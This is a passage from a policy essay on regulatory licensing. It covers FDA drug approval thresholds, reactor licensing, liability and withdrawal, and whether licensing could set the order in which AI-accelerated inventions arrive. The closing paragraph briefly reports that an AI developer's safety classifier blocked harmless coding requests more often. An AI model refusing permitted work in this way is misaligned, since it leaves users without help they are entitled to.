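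$$0.25 \times 0.30 \times \$10\text{ billion} = \$750\text{ million}$$

and cheating doesn't pay. These figures are invented, but they also show where the incentive fails. A company with one drug and nothing else in development has no future approvals to lose, so only fines and lawsuits deter it.

An unapproved drug is also hard to sell. Insurers usually pay only for drugs that are on their lists and prescribed by licensed doctors, which helps enforce the law from outside the FDA. The AI Now Institute also counts whistleblowers among those who help with enforcement, and calls such people an important second line of defence where the FDA's own process has not been rigorous enough.

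Doctors and insurers keep out unapproved drugs much better than they keep out unapproved uses of approved drugs. A doctor may prescribe an approved drug "off-label", for a condition the FDA never assessed. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) report in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that about half of chemotherapy drug use is off-label. A 2001 survey of American doctors' offices implied about 150 million off-label uses of 160 drugs, 73 per cent of those uses with little or no scientific support. The FDA mostly leaves doctors alone, but companies that promote off-label uses can pay large sums. Pfizer paid $430 million in 2004 over the marketing of its drug Neurontin for conditions including headaches and bipolar disorder.

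An electricity company that wants a single reactor has few future licences at stake, but it can't hide a power station. AI developers release new models constantly, so they have as much reason as drug companies to stay on good terms with officials. That probably helps explain why OpenAI accepted a request with no legal force. But nobody like a doctor or an insurer controls users' access to an AI model. Those users are often employers, banks or police forces applying the model to other people, so they may have little reason to refuse an unapproved system.

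### Why agencies lean towards delay

A regulator can err by approving a bad product, or by rejecting or delaying a good one. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, give Vioxx and beta-blockers as examples. Merck withdrew Vioxx, an arthritis drug, in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist suggested that the drug had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. The late approval of beta-blockers may have caused a similar number of deaths, but Carpenter and Ting point out that nobody had confirmed the best-known estimate.

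Officials get blamed for approving harmful drugs like Vioxx. The patients can be identified, their families can sue, and Congress can hold hearings. People who die for lack of an unapproved drug usually never hear of it. Critics say these people lie in an "invisible graveyard", a phrase used in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market think tank FEE. According to a Hoover Institution essay, former FDA commissioner Donald Kennedy thought individual officials were not wholly to blame for responding to these incentives.

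Viscusi and Zeckhauser express the bias as a weight. Let $i$ be the chance that a drug saves a patient's life, $r$ the chance that it kills the patient, and $w$ the number of preventable deaths that a regulator treats as equal to one death caused by the drug. The regulator approves the drug if

$$i > w \times r$$

A drug that saves 15 patients in 100 and kills 10 saves five lives on balance. A regulator that gives deaths caused by the drug the same weight as deaths it prevents ($w = 1$) would approve it. A regulator that gives them twice the weight ($w = 2$) would reject it, and five more people in every 100 would die. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think $w$ should be 1. A higher weight might be justified if deaths from one medicine frighten people away from others, but that would require evidence about how many people are put off.

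The strength of this bias varies. Harm from an approved product can also be hard to see. Heart attacks are common, so it took a clinical trial to show that Vioxx was causing some of them. And patients who know about a drug they can't get can protest loudly, as people with AIDS did in 1988. Carpenter and Ting expect groups for particular diseases to press for speed and consumer-safety groups to press for caution. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* even argues that drug regulators have become risk-seeking, citing the FDA's approval of new Alzheimer's drugs. The NRC faced much less pressure to hurry, because people made ill by coal smoke had no reason to connect their illness with a delayed reactor.

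### A standard of proof that depends on the disease

The FDA's usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial, however serious the disease. Its expedited programmes allow quicker reviews or surrogate endpoints, but their published descriptions do not mention a different threshold. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) propose setting the threshold for each disease at the level that does patients the least harm overall. They use Bayesian decision analysis, which assigns probabilities to whether a drug works and a level of harm to each possible mistake.

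Suppose that $N$ people have the disease and each half of the trial has $n$ patients. Let $c_1$ be the harm to a patient from a useless drug with side effects, and $c_2$ the harm from going without an effective one. A useless drug passes with probability $\alpha$, and an effective drug fails with probability $\beta$. If the drug is equally likely to be useless or effective, the expected harm is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[N(c_1\alpha + c_2\beta) + n(c_1 + \gamma N c_2)\right]$$

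The first part is the harm from wrong decisions. The second is the harm from the trial itself, because participants may be taking a useless drug, and each extra participant delays everyone's access to an effective one. The small constant $\gamma$ measures that delay.

Pancreatic cancer, for example, has a severity $c_2$ of 0.71 on a scale where 1 is death, while $c_1$ is 0.07 for every drug. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, calculates that the best trial would have 1,027 patients in each arm and a threshold of 27.9 per cent. In a trial of that size, the normal threshold would pass an effective drug about 81 per cent of the time, and the looser one nearly 99 per cent. The looser threshold would pass 25 more of every 100 useless drugs and 18 more of every 100 effective ones. Missing an effective drug does ten times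 as much harm per patient as approving a useless one, so the gain is about seven times the loss.

The 2019 paper puts the best threshold for pancreatic cancer at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly on average, it is 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, stricter than the present rule. So the FDA could be too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others.

The general idea is sound, but the exact thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60 per cent instead of 50, the best threshold rises to 51.2 per cent, so a useless drug is more likely to pass than fail. Doctors would then learn rather little from an approval. The calculation also leaves out what patients and insurers would pay for useless drugs.

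Companies would respond to a looser standard too. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) uses $200 million as the cost of a large trial. If a useless drug had a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, a company that knew it was useless would gain from testing it only if approval were worth more than $8 billion. At 27.9 per cent, that threshold would fall to about $720 million. More useless drugs might then enter trials, making the 50 per cent assumption too optimistic. The same paper suggests loosening the standard for less lucrative drugs, where companies have less incentive to test ones they know are useless.

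The FDA has not gone nearly this far. It issued guidance on Bayesian trials in January 2026, but the first approach in that guidance is to match the usual error rate, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog.

### Gates before sale and remedies after it

A regulator can accept more risk when it approves a product if it can correct a mistake later. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models the choice between licences, forced withdrawal and liability. In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Tests before launch and experience afterwards gradually change everyone's estimate of the chance that it is good. If the estimate falls low enough during testing, the firm gives up. If the estimate rises high enough, the product goes on sale, but it comes off the market if the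 estimate later drops too far.

A firm with no regulation earns the same from a bad product as from a good one, so it launches at once and never withdraws. Each of the three tools changes this in a different way:

- **Liability** makes the firm pay for harm while a bad product is on sale. If the firm also receives the whole benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm leads it to act exactly as society would want. But if much of the benefit goes to other people, full liability makes the firm give up testing too soon.
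- **Forced withdrawal** can take the product off the market at the same point without charging the firm for earlier harm. The firm has more to gain from a launch, so it is more willing to pay for tests.
- **A licence** lets the regulator decide when the product goes on sale as well as when it comes off. The firm still decides whether to keep testing, and a very strict standard may make it stop.

The more a good product benefits people other than its maker, the more the government should rely on licences and the less on liability. If those benefits are large enough, it should drop liability altogether and approve products on somewhat weaker evidence than would otherwise be ideal, because a stricter standard would lead makers to test too little. Henry and colleagues find roughly this pattern in practice. Lawsuits are the main control on ordinary consumer goods, aircraft makers face both certification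 and large claims, and drugs go through long trials but rarely lead to liability. Several governments also protected makers of COVID-19 vaccines from lawsuits.

Relying on regulators to withdraw approval later is risky because some harm has to occur first. The government certified the Boeing 737 MAX 394 days after its first flight and grounded it only after crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that an uncertain product can still be the better choice because of the chance to learn about it. Suppose drug A is certain to save a net one life per 100 patients, while drug B is equally likely to save a net five or lose three, an average of one saved. Each treats 100 patients a year, and after one year doctors know whether B is helpful or harmful. Over two years, A saves two lives. B saves an average of one in the first year and 2.5 in the second, because the FDA withdraws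 it if it is harmful, for a total of 3.5. This advantage depends on officials discovering the harm and acting on it. Withdrawals are rare but do happen. Of 548 new drugs approved from 1975 to 1999, 16 later left the market.

Reviewing a decision after approval works less well when the decision is hard to undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, examine when a regulator should promise not to review a decision again. Reactors are well suited to such a promise, because the older procedure reopened safety questions after the owner had spent most of the money. The 1989 reform was a partial promise of this kind. Published AI weights are the extreme case, because a regulator can't recall them and has to rely on the check before release.

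Remedies after sale also give firms little reason to look for problems. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a regulator that can act only once a product is on the market. When the rules lead that regulator to make the best decisions, the firm spends nothing on investigating harm early. If the firm expects to stay on the market, finding a danger only brings a fine. If it expects a ban, disclosing the danger could save the product, but the fine would take all the profit. A licence avoids this problem because the firm has to produce the evidence before it can sell anything.

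### Screening and slowing

A licensing rule screens products if it helps good ones pass more often or sooner than bad ones. If it makes both wait equally long, it only slows them down.

Testing drugs in stages lets companies drop most of them before paying for the largest trials, in Phase 3. By the FDA's rough figures, only about 23 of every 100 drugs that enter human testing get that far. Reactor licensing also had stages, but companies spent most of their money before the last one, so a failure at that stage was the most expensive.

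Clear standards let a firm find out early whether its product is likely to pass, which helps explain why published guidelines sped up the approval of medical devices. Regulators still have to learn from accidents, and leaving the rules unchanged after the Browns Ferry fire and Three Mile Island would have been reckless. The high costs came from applying new rules to half-built plants. A regulator could apply most changes only to future plants and require backfits only for dangers serious enough to justify tearing out finished work.

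Priority lanes screen only if most products stay out of them, which is no longer true of the FDA's.

A queue delays applications without screening them. When the AEC's caseload outgrew its staff in the late 1960s, sound applications waited behind weak ones, as they later did in the FDA's generic-drug backlog. Giving reviewers unlimited time makes the delays worse, but a deadline without enough staff may replace slow decisions with careless ones. The NRC now runs that risk, which the FDA's user fees were meant to avoid.

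Acting quickly also doesn't prove that a regulator is screening effectively. The government stopped Fable within days of its release, but according to Anthropic, other models could write the same exploit as Fable.

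## Could licensing decide the order in which AI-invented technologies arrive?

Licensing has rarely had much chance to change the order in which technologies arrive. A later invention overtakes an earlier one only if it takes less time to deploy and the time saved exceeds the earlier one's head start. Head starts have often lasted years, but AI could make them very short. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think it more likely than not that AI will drive a century of technological progress in about a decade, once it can match human researchers. At that pace, a five-year gap between two inventions would shrink to six months. Fairly small differences in how regulators treat two products would then determine which arrived first, though existing rules do not make the more dangerous one wait longer.

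### Three inventions in six months

Suppose that inventors produce A, then B, then C, and that their deployment lags are 8 years, 4 years and 1 year.

| Pace | Invented | Lags of A, B and C | In use | Order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow invention | Years 0, 5 and 10 | 8, 4 and 1 years | Years 8, 9 and 11 | A, B, C |
| Invention 20 times faster | Months 0, 3 and 6 | 8, 4 and 1 years | Years 8, 4.25 and 1.5 | C, B, A |
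| Invention and lags both 20 times faster | Months 0, 3 and 6 | 4.8, 2.4 and 0.6 months | Months 4.8, 5.4 and 6.6 | A, B, C |

When all three inventions come within six months of each other, the lags alone set the order of arrival, because even the two closest lags differ by three years. C would arrive first and A last, whatever order they were invented in.

The bottom row shows that this happens only if invention speeds up and the lags do not shorten. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that if every process in history ran faster by the same factor, the same events would happen sooner. But they expect an uneven speed-up, with mathematics, computer science and computational biology moving fastest, and drug development moving more slowly because it depends on experiments that are hard to speed up.

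Official schedules are also hard to speed up. The FDA must give 15 days' notice of a meeting of its outside advisers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this may be one reason the meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results. If inventions arrived ten times as often, a 15-day notice period would delay as many of them at any one time as a 150-day period would today.

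Early signs suggest that scientists are generating hypotheses faster than they can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that AI is moving the bottleneck in science towards physical experiments and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders. This is only weak evidence about deployment lags, because an untested hypothesis is far from being a product awaiting a licence, and about a quarter of the scientists said their backlog had shrunk.

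### Lags that follow danger

When one product is invented only shortly before another, licensing can decide which arrives first, but it won't necessarily favour the right one. To put a defence ahead of the dangerous product it protects against, licensing would have to give the dangerous product the 8-year lag and the defence the 1-year lag. Existing lags depend mostly on a product's category and how long it takes to test.

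Protective products often take a long time to reach the public. A vaccine usually takes ten years or longer, and a trial of a treatment for early cancer can take 18 years. Dangerous technologies can face shorter delays or none. In June 2026 the US government imposed a 19-day hold on an AI model that could write working exploits, and someone who makes a pathogen in secret doesn't seek approval.

Regulators treat preventive medicines strictly partly because healthy people take them, so even uncommon side effects matter. Evidence also builds up slowly, because most people in a trial would have stayed well anyway. The problem is worst for a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has released yet, because nobody in an ordinary Phase 3 trial would fall ill and the trial would never finish. Since 2002 the FDA has been able to approve some such products on evidence from animals when a trial in people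 would be unethical or impossible, but animals can respond differently from people.

AI is likely to speed up research most in fields where researchers can test ideas on a computer, and governments do not license most of those fields. If the rules stay the same, new software would tend to arrive first and new medicines last. That is a bad order if the software helps people design pathogens and the medicines protect against them. It is less of a problem in computer security, where the defence is usually software too.

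### What a deliberate design would add

The FDA judges a medicine mainly by whether it helps or harms the people who take it. Regulators trying to control the order in which technologies arrive would also have to consider what harm a product could do to everyone else if someone misused it, and whether it protects against other products that could do such harm.

Officials could then speed up the deployment of defensive technologies. Gathering evidence takes up most of the deployment lag, so a quicker review would help less than public money for trials, prototypes that have already passed early tests, and permission to use a surrogate endpoint where the danger is urgent. For hazardous classes of product, officials could require stronger evidence, such as proof that the maker can control who buys the product and disable it after sale.

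Officials would sometimes put a product in the wrong lane. Suppose approval takes 1 year in the fast lane and 8 years in the slow lane, and officials classify each product correctly 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that one dangerous product and one defence are invented within six months of each other, and either is equally likely to come first.

| How officials classify the pair | Chance | Does the defence arrive first? |
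|---|---|---|
| Both correctly | 64% | Always |
| One correctly, so both use the same lane | 32% | Half the time |
| Both wrongly | 4% | Never |

The defence arrives first 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if both products had the same lag, so even fairly rough judgments would help. However, many inventions are both dangerous and protective, and there may be no correct lane for those.

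A more direct method would be to forbid the sale of a hazardous product until a particular defence was in use. Among legal products, this would guarantee that the defence came first, however long each took to reach the market. The June 2026 order on AI models had a similar aim, since it let people who protect critical infrastructure use a model before the public could. But under a sales ban, a product with many harmless uses might stay off the market permanently if the defence never arrived. Companies selling competing products could also profit by delaying the defence.

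Companies would have a strong incentive to describe their products as defensive, and expedited review could become as crowded as it is at the FDA. To prevent this, the criteria would have to be narrow and public, unlike those for the FDA's national priority vouchers.

### What a licence can hold back

| Kind of invention | How far a licence can delay it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs, implants and large plants | For years | The maker needs hospitals, insurers or a visible site |
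| Software | For weeks or months, if one company keeps control of it | Nobody can recall published copies |
| Products of small workshops, such as drones | Somewhat, through suppliers | The makers are hard to find, but they may need particular parts or materials |
| Weapons built by states | Hardly at all | The government that would enforce the rule is also the buyer |

Several of the inventions that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse most are outside the first row. They calculate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. A group building such a swarm would not apply for a product licence, and inspectors could easily miss the building.

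For dangers of this kind, controls on materials and equipment may work better than controls on the finished product. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make this case for biological weapons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They would have companies screen orders for synthetic biology products and officials track access to dangerous materials, because an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. These measures work whether or not AI helped design the weapon.

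If even one country does not require a license for a product, people there can use it first, and a pathogen or malicious software would spread beyond its borders. Some knowledge is itself dangerous, such as the recipe for a pathogen, and a rule about selling products comes too late once someone has published that knowledge.

Licensing is also less of a constraint on new, off-label uses of old medicines. Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA* (2025) describes a large opportunity for AI to find such uses among thousands of approved drugs. Its example is dexamethasone, an old steroid that doctors began using for severe COVID-19 without waiting for a new FDA approval. They still relied on evidence from a large British trial, which took time to gather. Off-label use may be one of the quickest routes from an AI discovery to a working defence.

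### Ten times as many applications

A licence can set a sensible order only if the agency can keep up with applications. The FDA had approved 40 novel drugs by 11 September 2026, a pace of about 57 a year, compared with 46 in all of 2025. If refusals are ignored and approvals are taken as a simple measure of how many applications the agency can handle, a tenfold increase due to AI would mean about 570 applications a year for an agency that can handle about 57.

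| Reviewers' output compared with now | Applications handled in a year | Left over after one year | Extra wait for the next applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 57 | 513 | 9 years |
| Twice | 114 | 456 | 4 years |
| Five times | 285 | 285 | 1 year |
| Ten times | 570 | 0 | None |

The extra wait grows with each year of the surge. If the regulator's output did not increase, a company applying at the end of the second year would wait 18 years. The example is extreme, but the FDA's generic-drug backlog was a milder version of it.

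A long queue would give officials more power over the order, because moving a drug to the front would save years instead of months. They would have to use that power sparingly, or the urgent applications would form a long queue of their own. If only a tenth of applications could go to the front, the FDA could handle all 57 on time at its present output. In 2025, 72 per cent of new drugs used a fast lane. If the same share of applications could go to the front, about 410 would compete for 57 places, and after one year the next urgent applicant would wait more than six years.

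Companies pay a fee with most applications, so ten times as many applications would bring in roughly ten times the fees. Trained reviewers are harder to get than money, as the FDA found with generic drugs, and the agency already has many vacancies.

AI could make each reviewer more productive. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, describes Elsa, a language model that the FDA introduced across the agency to help staff write and summarise reports. In December 2025 the agency announced that it would also use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, to support pre-approval reviews, inspections and administrative work. The number of AI uses it reported rose by 148 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

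That figure is a count of uses, not hours saved, so it doesn't show whether the FDA is getting closer to doubling its output, let alone multiplying it by ten. Makary, who championed the plan, has left, as have the agency's chief AI officer and acting chief information officer.

The NRC handles few applications for new reactors, so the length of each one matters more than the number. Software that compared a new safety analysis with decades of older ones might help a lot. But if applicants use AI to write longer analyses, reviewers may save little time.

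Even if reviews were instant, new drugs would still need trials. Companies study roughly 800 patients for a typical new drug, so 570 drugs a year would need about 460,000 patients instead of 46,000. These figures exclude patients in trials of drugs that fail. Slow enrolment was already delaying drug development in 2025, which suggests that in a surge of new drugs, companies would run short of trial patients before regulators ran short of reviewers.

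### Could better drugs shorten their own trials?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress into 5 to 10 (cited in Jankowski, 2024). In *Amodei's compressed century stops at deployment*, Jankowski accepts this for the science but thinks the compression stops when people have to put the results to use.

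Amodei later suggested in an interview that trials would get much faster as AI designed better drugs, and might take a year. The statistics partly support this. Suppose that half the patients in a trial get a new drug, and let $h$ be their death rate divided by that of the other patients. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting the benefit at the FDA's usual standard, the trial needs about this many deaths:

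$$\frac{4\,(1.96+1.28)^2}{(\ln h)^2}$$

A trial must record about 87 deaths to show that a drug halves the death rate, and about 3,800 to show that a drug lowers it by a tenth. If 4 per cent of untreated patients die each year, a trial with 3,000 patients could show the larger benefit in about a year, not counting enrolment, but showing the smaller one in that time would take about 100,000 patients.

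Amodei's argument is a good one for drugs that work extremely well. But Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress, and the long gaps between rentosertib's trials support this. A better molecule makes it easier to sign up hospitals and raise money only by making people keener to take part. A one-year trial also can't show whether a drug is safe to take for 20 years.

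If Amodei is right, the drugs with the largest effects will be approved first. That would be good for patients, but the size of a drug's benefit has little to do with how well it protects the public from dangerous technologies.

### Would the rules hold?

Governments might also drop the rules once the gains from ignoring them became large enough. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) judge it unlikely that regulation of AI would prevent explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by more than 30 per cent in a year. They argue that the economic and military gains would be so large that controls on AI would resemble nuclear arms control, which has been patchy, more than the regulation of nuclear power. During the Industrial Revolution, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines,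 blueprints and workers from the 1780s to the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the bans did not meaningfully slow the spread of the technology.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect similar pressure on the rules that slow down factories and power plants. They argue that this pressure would build even if only a few countries relaxed their rules, because those countries would grow so fast that the advantage would be obvious to everyone else.

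Drug companies may already have an alternative to the FDA. Marginal Revolution predicts that cheaper AI-designed drugs will make other regulators more competitive with the FDA, especially China's. China's market is now large and wealthy enough to support new drugs by itself, its regulators have streamlined approvals, and the country produces more new drugs than Europe. Competition from other regulators would weaken American control over the order in which drugs arrive, although Chinese officials could still impose an order of their own.

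Narayanan and Kapoor expect the rules to stay in place. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, often because of regulation such as the FDA's supervision of medical devices. They expect the economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity, whose productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to become clear. They also think that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow a rapid increase in experiments on people.

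The two sides disagree less about licensing than they first appear to. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether regulation could keep growth at its historical pace for several decades, and they accept that it might delay the effects of AI. If two technologies are invented six months apart, licensing can reverse their order by delaying the first a little over six months longer than the second, so rules too weak to stop a technology for a generation could still determine which of the two arrives first.

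MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress could fit into a decade even with no progress in medicine. If so, governments could keep drug licensing and still get very fast growth, so they would face more pressure to loosen the rules for power plants and factories than for medicines.

When the US government badly wanted COVID-19 vaccines and, more recently, new reactors, it loosened the rules considerably but kept the basic requirement for permission. The FDA shortened the safety follow-up for the vaccines but still insisted on a large trial. The Energy Department let some experimental reactors start without an NRC licence, but companies that wanted to build commercial ones still had to get a construction permit.

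These cases give more reason to hope that licensing would survive than that it would put the right technologies first. In 2020 the government hurried a defence, much as a deliberately designed licensing system would, but in 2025 it hurried reactors because it wanted more electricity. Officials speed up what they want most, which could easily be a dangerous technology with great military or economic value. The restrictions on AI models in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, although officials believed the models posed a security risk.

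An approved defence must also be adopted before it can protect anyone. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, a defence could win approval years before the danger appeared and still be missing from most hospitals or power stations when it was needed. Attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change how it works.

### Licensing the inventor or the inventions

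Governments could instead license the AI systems that do the inventing. There are far fewer leading models than inventions, and officials can find the companies that train them. This would also cover software and designs for small workshops, which product licences mostly don't cover.

Holding back an AI model delays everything it would have invented, including defences, but doesn't change the order in which those inventions arrive. To change the order, officials have to let some people use the model before others.

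The value of that early access depends on how long the defence takes. If defenders got a model six months before attackers had anything as good, they could find and fix many software flaws in that time. But a vaccine that took as long as Moderna's would arrive about five months too late, while one that met CEPI's 100-day target would arrive nearly three months early. Early access to AI works much better if governments have already shortened the lags for defences.

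Six months may be about as much as a government could get. Kapoor and Narayanan think that adversaries can match the leading models within months, and they warn against relying on a single chokepoint, because one breakthrough that made training cheaper could remove it. A licence based on computing power would weaken even without a breakthrough. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halves every 9 to 16 months. If the same held for the models that do research, a developer could match a model at the licensing threshold with a tenth of the computing power after two and a half to four and a half years. Officials would have to keep lowering the threshold and would have more developers to watch each time.

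Licensing each invention, rather than the AI models that produce inventions, lets officials examine a particular drug or reactor and treat it differently from the next one. But they need enough staff to do this, and they can assess only what people submit. Governments could license medicines and large plants individually and use controls on AI models for inventions that would never reach a regulator.

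Developers can also influence the order by training a model to help with vaccines but refuse to help with pathogens. This takes effect before anything is invented, and it stops weapons without delaying defences. Training a model to do this precisely is hard because vaccine researchers also need to understand pathogens. Anthropic had the same difficulty with software when Fable's new classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often.
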